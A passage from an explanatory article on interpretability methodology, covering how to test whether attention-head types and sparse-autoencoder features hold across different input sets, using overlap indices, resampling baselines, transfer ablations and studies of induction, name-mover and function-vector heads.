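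In the second case, Zhi and colleagues tested four other detectors on 1,610 real photographs from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and on 446 synthetic images of scenes such as illegal parking and water rescue. They compared scores on eight types of object that occur in both sets, such as cars and pedestrians. This time every model scored higher on the synthetic images, but by very different amounts. Faster R-CNN came first on the real photographs and last on the synthetic images, and three of the six pairwise comparisons between models reversed. The order on the real photographs may have been uncertain, because the four scores lay within about two points of each other and the researchers did not resample this case. But on the synthetic images, Faster R-CNN trailed the winner by almost 13 points.

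They also compared the synthetic images with real photographs of the same scenes. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. In three of the five kinds of scene, only about 1% of the synthetic objects, or fewer, were as small as the smallest quarter of real objects. Both sets of images used the same names for objects, which had hidden these gaps. The researchers do not claim that the gaps caused the reversal, since the two cases differ in task, models and image generator.

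### A procedure

The evidence favours testing the categories on several additional sets of inputs. Most should differ from the original inputs in one property, so that if the categories fail to hold, there is one likely cause. A final set should come from the population the claim is about.

In an invented example, a researcher uses templates such as "The cats near the tree sleep" to find a group of attention heads that carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. She claims that the heads also do this in English news articles. She could build the following sets of inputs, starting with the one that differs least from her templates.

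| Set | Example | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | "The dogs behind the house bark" | The words, with similar frequency in English | The heads depend on particular words |
| New order | "Near the tree the cats sleep" | The subject is no longer the first noun | The heads track the first noun |
| Longer gap | "The cats near the very old tree sleep" | The distance from subject to verb | The heads work only over short distances |
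| New format | The original sentence in the middle of a paragraph | The position in the prompt | The heads depend on the start of the text |
| Target | Sentences from news articles | Everything | The claim is too broad, for a reason still unknown |

The new order uses exactly the same words and the same length as the original, so only the order can explain a difference. Such pairs are rare. Usually the researcher has to match inputs as Felsen and colleagues did, choosing for each new sentence an old one with the same number of tokens, similar word frequencies and the same format. She should leave new sentences without a match out of the matched comparison and report how many there were. The remaining sentences may no longer be typical of the news, which is one reason she also needs the full, unmatched target set.

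A tester should not match the two sets of inputs on a property that her claim is about. If she claims that the heads work over long distances, matching the distance between subject and verb would remove what she wants to test. The same matched pair can also give different results for different components. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* compares natural-looking textures with noise that has the same mix of orientations and levels of detail. On average, cells in the primary visual cortex fire equally at both, while cells in the next area, V2, fire more at the textures. A tester who finds that a property has no effect in one layer of a network should not assume that it has no effect in other layers.

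Before running the test on the heads, the researcher should measure how much each new set differs from the old one. She can do this without a model, using a check like Zhi and colleagues'. She finds the length that a quarter of the old sentences fall below, then calculates the percentage of new sentences that fall below it. If that percentage is far from 25%, the two sets differ in sentence length. The same check works for word frequency and for the distance between subject and verb.

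Another check uses the model itself. Following the idea of Vamvas and Sennrich, she can compare the average log-probability per token that the model gives each set:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(x'_j),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the old inputs, $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ the new ones, and $s$ the log-probability of an input divided by its number of tokens. A large positive $D$ means that the model finds the new inputs less predictable. To see how large $D$ gets by chance, she can split the old set in half at random many times and compute it between the halves. Since each model assigns its own probabilities, $D$ can rank several new sets for one model, but it is a poor way to compare models. An average can also hide differences, so two sets with a $D$ of zero may still differ in their most surprising sentences.

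The target set should come from the source that the claim names, for example articles that several newspapers published after the model's training ended, or real conversations for a claim about misbehaviour. If the heads pass there, the claim has the support it needs, whatever happened on the other sets. If they pass every set that changes one property but fail on the articles, either a property missing from the researcher's list matters or several changes together cause a failure that none causes alone. She can't find out which by testing more articles. She needs to look at the ones that failed, guess what they have in common, and build another synthetic set that varies only that.

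## Comparing the categories from two sets of inputs: overlap, noise and transfer

A researcher can compare a category found on one set of inputs with its counterpart from a second set in five steps. She derives the category again from the second set, measures how much it overlaps with the original, and calculates how much overlap to expect by chance. She then derives the category from a fresh sample of the original inputs and measures how much it changes, which gives her the resampling baseline. Finally, she runs a transfer test in both directions, testing the category from each set, unchanged, on the other.

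*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2021) distinguishes between the purposes of the first and last steps. Rerunning the method on new data shows whether somebody who had started there would have found similar groups, while carrying the old groups over shows whether they describe the new data well. To check whether items keep their groups, a researcher does both on the new data and compares the results.

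A grouping of attention heads is easy to apply to a second set of inputs, because every input runs through the same heads. Applying a grouping takes more work when the researcher has grouped the inputs themselves, such as conversations sorted by type of misbehaviour, because the second set contains different conversations. She then needs a rule, learned from the first set, that assigns each new item to an old group. If she found the groups with k-means, which puts each item in the group with the nearest average, the natural rule is to assign each new item to the nearest old average. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) demonstrates this approach on two datasets. For each, the researchers found clusters in a random 70% of the data, trained a classifier to predict them, and compared its predictions on the remaining 30% with clusters found separately in that 30%. The predictions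 and the new clusters agreed well for the four clusters in one dataset, but in the other the labels of two clusters were mixed up.

The procedure has to be the same for both sets of inputs, including the cutoffs and the number of groups (or factors, in factor analysis). Ullmann and colleagues add that the researcher should settle these choices before seeing the second dataset.

### Overlap between two lists

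Suppose the researcher looking for heads that carry the subject's number to the verb has a model with 144 attention heads. (All figures in this example are invented.) She ablates each head in turn, ranks the heads by how much accuracy the model loses in choosing the right verb, and keeps the top ten. She does this once with her templates and once with news articles, and six heads appear on both lists.

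The Jaccard index divides the number of members two sets share by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{6}{14}=0.43.$$

Two lists of ten heads that share six have a Jaccard index of 0.43, because the four unshared heads from each list count in the denominator. Lists that share nine of ten heads score only 0.82. Unequal list lengths distort the index further. If the templates yielded five heads and the articles twenty, the index could not exceed 0.25, even if all five were among the twenty. The index also gives every head the same weight, so losing the most important head lowers it no more than losing the tenth most important.

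Chance also contributes. Two lists of $k$ members drawn at random from $n$ candidates share $k^2/n$ on average, as Kuncheva shows in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. For lists of ten from 144 heads that is 0.69 heads, and the average Jaccard index is about 0.04. Random lists would share six or more heads fewer than four times in a million, so the researcher can dismiss chance here. She could not do so with long lists. If each list held half the heads, random lists would score about 0.33, the same as two lists of ten that share five. Kuncheva's remedy is to rescale the overlap:

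$$\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected by chance}}{\text{maximum}-\text{expected by chance}}.$$

The result is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones, whatever their length. For the number of shared heads, it is $(6-0.69)/(10-0.69)=0.57$.

The correction depends on which heads could have made the list. Suppose that only heads in the upper half of the network could carry the subject's number. Random lists drawn from those 72 heads would have a Jaccard index of about 0.08, twice the earlier figure. This doesn't change the conclusion in this example, but with longer lists or fewer eligible heads, an overlap that looked impressive could turn out to be close to chance.

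### Whole groupings and whole rankings

Some categories sort every item into a group, for example when ten tests split into five of maths and five of reading. The Rand index compares two such groupings by looking at every pair of items. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, write it as

$$RI=\frac{N_{11}+N_{00}}{\binom{N}{2}},$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $N_{11}$ the number of pairs that both groupings put together, and $N_{00}$ the number that both keep apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects it for chance:

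$$ARI=\frac{RI-E[RI]}{1-E[RI]}.$$

Here $E[RI]$ is the average Rand index of random groupings. Identical groupings score 1, random ones average 0, and groupings that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

Suppose regrouping the ten tests using new questions puts one maths test in the reading group. The ten tests make 45 pairs, and the two groupings agree on 36 of them, so the Rand index is 0.80. Random groupings with the same group sizes average 0.50, which makes the adjusted Rand index 0.60.

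Without the adjustment, one large group can make a poor match look good. If the researcher treats her 144 heads as two groups, selected and unselected, the Rand index between her two lists is 0.89, but the adjusted index is 0.53. Most of the unadjusted score comes from pairs among the 130 heads on neither list, which make up 8,385 of the 10,296 pairs.

The usual adjustment assumes that random groupings have the same number of groups, of the same sizes, as the real ones. Gates and Ahn object that many methods don't fit this assumption. K-means, for example, fixes the number of groups but lets their sizes vary. If random groupings of the ten tests can have any number of groups of any size, the expected Rand index rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and the adjusted index falls from 0.60 to 0.33. A tester should choose the model of chance that matches how the method forms groups, and register that choice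 along with the pass mark.

The third measure compares scores for every component and so needs no cutoff. Spearman's rank correlation, which Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown analyse in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{f=1}^{d}(r_f-r'_f)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of components and $r_f$ and $r'_f$ are the ranks of component $f$ on the two sets of inputs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones, and −1 for reversed ones. A head that slips from tenth place to eleventh barely changes it.

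Rank correlation treats all ranks alike, although a category usually concerns only the top few. Suppose the ten highest-ranked of 144 heads swap places with the next ten and the rest stay where they are. The rank correlation is 0.996, but the two top-ten lists have no head in common. Now suppose the top ten stay in place and the others, whose effects are close to zero, fall in random order. The top-ten lists are identical, but the rank correlation averages about 0.19. A tester can use a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks, or report the rank correlation beside the Jaccard index and investigate when they disagree.

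### The resampling baseline

Even if templates and news articles called on exactly the same heads, the researcher's two lists would probably differ, because each comes from a limited sample. To find out by how much, she draws a second sample of templates, of the same size as the first, and derives the list again. The two template lists share eight heads, for a Jaccard index of $8/12=0.67$. That is a more realistic ceiling than 1, and she can put it in place of the maximum in Kuncheva's formula:

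$$\frac{0.43-0.04}{0.67-0.04}\approx 0.62.$$

A value of 0 would mean that the lists from templates and articles overlap no more than random lists, and a value of 1 that they overlap as much as two lists from templates. The value of 0.62 means that changing the inputs reduced the overlap by more than ordinary noise would, but by much less than the raw overlap of 0.43 suggests.

The exact figure depends on the index. Using the number of shared heads instead, the same formula gives $(6-0.69)/(8-0.69)=0.73$. The figure also depends on a fair baseline. If the researcher derived the original lists from 2,000 sentences each but the baseline from 200, the baseline would be too noisy and the corrected agreement too high. News articles may also be noisier than templates, so she should measure a baseline for them too. When the baseline is itself close to chance, the denominator is nearly zero and the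 ratio means little. In that case she has not found a stable category on the first set of inputs that could transfer.

One pair of samples is weak evidence for a baseline, since the next pair might share seven heads or nine. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) treats stability as an unknown quantity that the researcher estimates from many samples. Its estimate, in terms of heads, is

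$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of heads, $\bar k$ is the average list length, and $s_f^2$ is the variance, across samples, of whether head $f$ makes the list. The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. When all lists have the same length, the result equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of lists, but this version also handles lists of different lengths and comes with confidence intervals. The intervals are needed because 100 samples make 4,950 pairs, and a researcher who treated those pairs as independent would be far too confident.

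The usual way to get many samples is the bootstrap, which draws inputs at random from the existing set, with replacement. For circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 such samples is above 0.8. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also uses the index to compare circuits from different samples. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values of $\hat\Phi$ above 0.75 are excellent. The invented example meets the $\hat\Phi$ standard but not the Jaccard one, because lists of ten heads that share eight have a $\hat\Phi$ of 0.79 and a Jaccard index of 0.67.

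### Transfer in both directions

Overlap measures how many heads the lists share. To test whether the listed heads contribute to accuracy, the researcher removes each list of heads and measures the drop in accuracy on both kinds of input, in percentage points. As a control, she removes ten random heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Loss on templates | Loss on news articles |
|---|---|---|
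| The ten found on templates | 30 | 28 |
| The ten found on news articles | 27 | 31 |
| Ten random heads | 2 | 2 |

The lists of heads should be compared within each column. Comparing 30 with 28 along the first row mixes the effect of the heads with the difficulty of the inputs, since accuracy may have further to fall on one set than on the other. On news articles, ablating the template heads lowers accuracy by 26 points more than ablating random heads does, and ablating the heads found on the articles lowers it by 29 points more. By this measure, the template heads have 90% of the effect of the heads found on the articles. On the templates, the heads found on the articles have 89% of the effect of the template heads.

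Testing in both directions guards against being misled by a lopsided result. Suppose removing the template heads had lowered the model's score on articles by 28 points, but removing the article heads had lowered its score on templates by only 10. Most of the heads she found using articles would then be ones the model does not need for templates, perhaps because news sentences also require it to keep track of longer phrases.

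Removing either list of heads can have nearly the same effect, even though the lists share only six heads, because some heads matter much more than others. If removing the six shared heads alone lowers the score by 26 points on either set, also removing the other four on each list lowers it by only one to five points more. Many heads just below the cutoff may have effects of the same size, so small differences between samples would decide which heads take the last four places. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility for circuits, where a measure that weighted each part by its importance might reveal a stable core and less important parts that change. The same pattern would appear if several heads did the same job, because each sample could favour a different one.

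Both lists may instead contain heads the model needs for almost everything. Removing them would then damage any task, on any inputs, and the table would look just as good. The researcher can check this by removing the heads and measuring the loss on a task unrelated to verbs. A 25-point loss there would mean that the category name is too narrow.

### Features that change with the random seed

The best-documented case of noisy categories involves sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

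$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i e_i.$$

Each direction $e_i$ is a feature, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Because the features come in no fixed order, they paired features across the two autoencoders with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in an activation and another for adding it back. They counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same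 partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B.

Suppose someone trains one autoencoder on web pages and another on computer code, and finds that they share 40% of their features. This is evidence that the model represents code differently only if two autoencoders trained on the same web pages with different random seeds share more than that. If they also share about 40%, the comparison has found no effect of the inputs.

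The counting rule also affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine between each feature and its closest counterpart, the fraction of features whose closest counterpart exceeds 0.7, and the fraction that meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a more lenient rule that ignores the detecting direction. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 contained each feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell between. The model and dictionary size also differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

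Unstable features individually affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an autoencoder's output and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features hurt next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9% of them, against 11.3% of stable features.

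The unstable features did not reappear individually across seeds, but together they filled much the same region of activation space each time. In three dimensions, for example, one autoencoder might describe every point with the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with the perpendicular axes (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in the second set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the first, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features, although both sets cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data whose true features they knew, where the autoencoders recovered the region those features occupied but not the features themselves.

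Unstable features can be useful even if their average effect is small. A researcher looking for signs of a rare behaviour wants features that are seldom active, and these are the least likely to reappear. Some unstable features also have clear meanings. One that Paulo and Belrose found with only one seed responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words.

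Training dozens of autoencoders to remove unstable features takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a single run can reveal much about which features are unstable. They trained three autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M at each of three limits on the number of active features per token. With a limit of 64, 64% of the features had a counterpart in both other runs. The share was 56% with a limit of 128 and only 3% with a limit of 256, partly because most features at that setting were never active.

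Lim and colleagues then tried to predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single autoencoder, such as how often the feature is active. They scored the predictions by AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5. With 64 active features, all six statistics together reached 0.869, against 0.610 for frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was crowding, meaning how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded features tended to be more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every seed would have to find an isolated direction but could divide up a crowded region in many ways.

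Crowding and stability are both measured from the angles between directions, so a feature in a crowded region might match a neighbour by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating one of the dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no feature had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. These results are compatible with the account of shared regions, which concerns the features that fail to match.

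A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. One of the predictor's six statistics varies 142 times as much in GPT-2, and it outweighed the others. When the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, which doesn't require knowing which features are stable, the score rose to 0.772. A transfer test can therefore fail because of the units of measurement, and a tester should decide in advance whether an "unchanged" predictor can have its inputs rescaled.

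All these autoencoders processed their text in a fixed order, which probably makes the seeds easier to match. A baseline that also varied the sample of text would very likely show more noise. Lim and colleagues point out that features active on the same tokens do not necessarily have the same causal role, and that establishing this would take interventions like those in the transfer table.

### When a test finds no difference

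On news articles, the template heads cost 28 points and the heads found on the articles cost 31. A researcher who reports "no significant difference" between them may simply have used too few sentences. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For the usual 5% significance level and a power of 80%, the number of sentences needed is roughly

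$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the difference from sentence to sentence. Suppose the model gets 9% of the sentences right only when the template heads are missing, and 6% right only when the other list is missing. Then $\delta$ is 0.03, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.149, and she needs about 1,300 sentences. With 200 the power is about 20%, so four times out of five she would miss a difference that is really there.

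Adding sentences creates a different problem, since almost any two lists will show some difference in a large enough test. The researcher therefore needs to test whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Suppose she registered a margin of five points and observes a difference of three. With 200 sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points, so she can't rule out a loss well beyond her margin. With 2,000 it runs from 1.3 to 4.7, so the template heads are measurably worse, but the category passes because the whole interval is within her margin.

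Even with a large sample, a test can miss a real difference, for example because the ablation code has a fault or the task is so easy that the model succeeds without the heads. A finding of no difference therefore also needs a positive control, a case where the researcher knows that an effect exists and checks that the test detects it. She could replace three of the six shared heads on the template list with random heads and run the transfer test again. The loss on news articles should clearly shrink. If it stays near 28 points, the test can't distinguish a good list from a damaged one, and the similar figures in the table are no evidence that the category holds. The three heads should come from the shared six because the other four do so little that replacing them might change nothing even in a sound test.

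A finding that two categories differ needs the reverse check, testing the comparison method on a pair known to be the same. Paulo and Belrose describe such a pair for autoencoders. Shuffling the order of an autoencoder's features produces a copy that looks different when compared position by position but contains exactly the same features. A matching procedure that reported less than full overlap between the two would be faulty, and any low overlap it reported between autoencoders trained from different seeds would be unreliable.

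## Testing types of attention heads and selective units

Researchers usually assign attention heads to types by scoring every head in a model and labeling the highest-scoring ones. The score depends on the inputs and on what the researcher measures, and later studies often change both. So when a type seems not to hold in a later study, the heads may behave differently on the new inputs, or the researchers may have measured different things under the same name.

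### Induction heads and random tokens

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic at first used the name "induction head" loosely, for a group of behaviours that tended to occur together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) replaced this with a two-part test on a sequence of random tokens repeated in full. An induction head must do prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and copying, which means raising the model's score for the token it attends to. In "lamp seven of green lamp seven of green", for example, the head at the second "seven" should attend to the first "of" and make "of" more likely to come next.

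Later work often keeps only the prefix-matching part and calls it the induction score. On a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compute the score of head $a$ as

$$I(a)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\alpha_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the second copy of the $i$-th token to the token right after the first copy. Dividing by 50 keeps the score between 0 and 1, and Yin and Steinhardt average it over 1,000 random sequences. The score doesn't measure copying, so a head could score high and still make the model less likely to predict the correct token.

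Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads have a much broader role than copying and account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text, without any change to its weights. They identified the heads by their behavior on random tokens, then ran experiments to test the heads' role in real text. Across 34 transformers, induction heads formed early in training, at the same point as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They stressed that the evidence for large models was only correlational.

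### Head types named on sentence templates

In the same year, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach in *Interpretability in the Wild*, starting from a task and then naming head types. They gave GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, sentences like "After John and Mary went to the park, John gave a ball to", which should end with "Mary". They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Then they traced which heads affected the answer and sorted 26 of them into seven types by what each did in these sentences.

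The best-known type is the name mover, which attends from the end of the sentence to the earlier names and copies the one it attends to. When "John" appears a second time, duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to the word after it. Other heads use the output of both to steer the name movers away from "John".

Wang and colleagues then tested some of the types on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Two previous-token heads had the model's two highest scores for attending to the preceding token. Two of the three duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Two of the four induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (head 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6), were among the five heads with the highest induction scores. They also passed the copying test, as they were among the 20 heads that contributed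 most to predicting the next token.

The remaining heads of these types already had weak attention on the templates, or attention spread over several words, and Wang and colleagues had labelled them "fuzzy". The fuzzy duplicate-token head, 0.10, did not stand out on random tokens. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a name that has appeared before, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Its category therefore holds only if it is narrowed from "duplicate-token head" to "duplicate-token head for names".

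The result for the name movers was less expected. Random tokens contain few names, yet most of the name movers, including the backup and negative ones described below, wrote in the direction of the correct next token in the repeated sequence, or against it. A head that moves names in one kind of text therefore also helps to continue repetitions in another. These may be two separate jobs, or the head may have one job, which is to copy whichever earlier token the rest of the model picks out. In that case, it would look like a name mover only because the correct answer in the templates is always a name. The test on random tokens cannot separate these explanations, since the heads would contribute under either one.

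The induction heads had the same attention pattern on random tokens and in the templates, but the model used their output differently. On random tokens, the output raises the probability of the next token in the repetition, while in the templates it gives other heads the position of the repeated name. A tester who compared only induction scores would conclude that the category holds on both kinds of input and would miss this difference.

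Ablation can also understate what a head does. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the same function. So if ablating the name movers has little effect on a new kind of text, that is only weak evidence that they do nothing there.

Later work still uses the names and tests from both 2022 studies, though GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. In January 2026, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira scored the heads of GPT-2 small again in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They used 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. On such sequences, a head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would have an induction score of about 0.007. The table shows the ten heads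 with the highest scores and the two heads from 2022 that were not among them.

| Head | Type in the 2022 study | Induction score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | None | 0.936 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.927 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.925 |
| 7.10 | None | 0.914 |
| 7.2 | None | 0.849 |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | 0.474 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.458 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.437 |
| 5.0 | None | 0.425 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 0.367 |
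| 5.8 | Induction (fuzzy) | Below 0.367 |
| 5.9 | Induction (fuzzy) | Below 0.367 |

Only 5.5 and 6.9 kept the name "induction head". This agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found on random tokens, so the heads had not changed. The new study only dropped two that had never passed the stricter test. The table also shows that three of the model's five strongest induction heads are missing from the 2022 list, because they did not matter enough for sentences about Mary and John. That list was not meant to cover all of the model's induction heads, and anyone who used it that way would have missed most of them.

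Two choices in the re-scoring affect which heads count as induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the top ten heads, although the scores drop from 0.849 to 0.474 after the fifth. They also allowed each head only one type and kept its 2022 name if it had one. As a result, head 5.0 is now an induction head with a score of 0.425, while head 9.9, which scores 0.458, remains a name mover. Head 10.7 shows why the copying test matters. It attends to the right place often enough to reach the top ten, but the negative name movers, including 10.7, push the model away from the correct token on repeated sequences.

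Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly wanted to compare heads without using any inputs. They measured how much two heads overlap in the directions in activation space that their weights read from and write to. Pairs of heads of the same type tended to overlap more than other pairs, with an AUC of 0.81. However, same-type pairs are rare, so most of the pairs ranked as similar still had different types. The result supports the grouping without relying on a new choice of text, although the types themselves were all identified using templates and random tokens.

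### Two meanings of in-context learning

Whether induction heads account for in-context learning depends on how a researcher measures that learning. Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. If the later token is easier to predict, the model has learned something from the text in between. Many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to do one more.

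A rival type of head is a strong candidate for explaining few-shot performance. In 2023 and 2024, two groups, led by Todd and by Hendel, found that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads in three steps. They ran the model on prompts for one task, each with ten example pairs, and recorded every head's average output $\bar a^t$. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word, so that the examples include "hot: cold" and "tall: short". They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer showed the task. Finally they ran the model on the shuffled prompts while replacing one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

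$$S_{FV}(a\mid\tilde p)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^t)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. The difference measures how much of the task this one head can restore, and they averaged it over many tasks.

The comparison of function-vector heads and induction heads covered 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two lists had no head in common, and in the others they shared 5% to 15%. The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the types are separate, because 2% of 144 heads is only three, and two lists that short would usually share none by chance. The cutoff also hid most of the relationship between the scores. In most models the function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the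 induction heads were about as high on the function-vector score.

Removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt ran a second version of the ablation. In it, they removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and separately removed function-vector heads but spared the top 2% of induction heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to score the heads, and the loss difference on 10,000 texts.

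| What the researchers measured | Induction heads removed, function-vector heads spared | Function-vector heads removed, induction heads spared |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same as removing random heads | Large drop, and a wider gap in larger models |
| Loss on the 50th token minus loss on the 500th, models above 345 million parameters | Larger effect | Smaller effect, but the gap narrows with size |

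Induction heads matter more by the measure Olsson and colleagues used, but function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, the measure most people have in mind. In the smallest model, the two types affected few-shot accuracy to a similar degree, which helps explain why earlier work on small models credited induction heads.

The comparison gave function-vector heads an advantage because the researchers chose them by their effect on few-shot prompts and then tested them on few-shot prompts for other tasks. They chose the induction heads on random tokens, which look nothing like those prompts. Using different tasks for scoring and testing rules out heads that matter for only one task, but the prompt format stays the same. A better-balanced design would also choose some heads by their effect on loss late in natural texts and test those on few-shot tasks. The result is still strong evidence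 against the claim that heads found on random tokens are mainly responsible for few-shot learning, at least in models of this size.

A head's type can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that induction is a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs throughout, with the induction score falling only because attention has spread over more uses. They doubt this because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowers accuracy a lot.

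### Sorting heads by the text they affect

Attention heads can also be classified by the kind of training text for which they matter. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a two-layer attention-only transformer. They first sorted its heads by behaviour. Some attended systematically to the previous or current token, and others were induction heads. The researchers classed the rest as multigram heads because ablating them harmed the model's prediction of multigrams, common token sequences that may contain gaps.

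They then asked how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's weights. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left[\overline{\ell_n(w)}-\ell_n(w^*)\right],$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples of text, $\beta$ is a constant, and the bar denotes an average over nearby settings of the head's weights, drawn at random with a preference for low loss. The estimate is high if small changes to the head raise the loss sharply. The researcher can choose which text to compute it on.

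Heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves of $\hat\lambda$ over training, and automatic clustering of the curves reproduced the types that the researchers had assigned by behaviour. This different kind of measurement supports the grouping, although only in a single very small architecture.

The model's two induction heads had almost the same value at the end of training when measured on the full mixture of training text, but on GitHub code one had a significantly higher value than the other. The researchers then ablated each head and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher value on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. Two multigram heads were involved in matching brackets, but as a group, the second layer's multigram heads mattered less on code than the induction heads did.

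Both induction heads would pass the random-token test, so it could not have distinguished them. The difference appeared when the researchers changed the source of the natural text. Wang, Hoogland and their colleagues caution that nobody knows the true value of $\hat\lambda$ in a transformer. They trust the order of two heads more than the values themselves, and this comparison needs only the order.

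### Units chosen by contrast

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by finding the brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted this method, called functional localization, to language models. The researcher records a model's activations on target inputs, which require some ability, and on control inputs, which do not, then selects the units whose activations differ most between the two. A unit is a single number in the activation at one layer.

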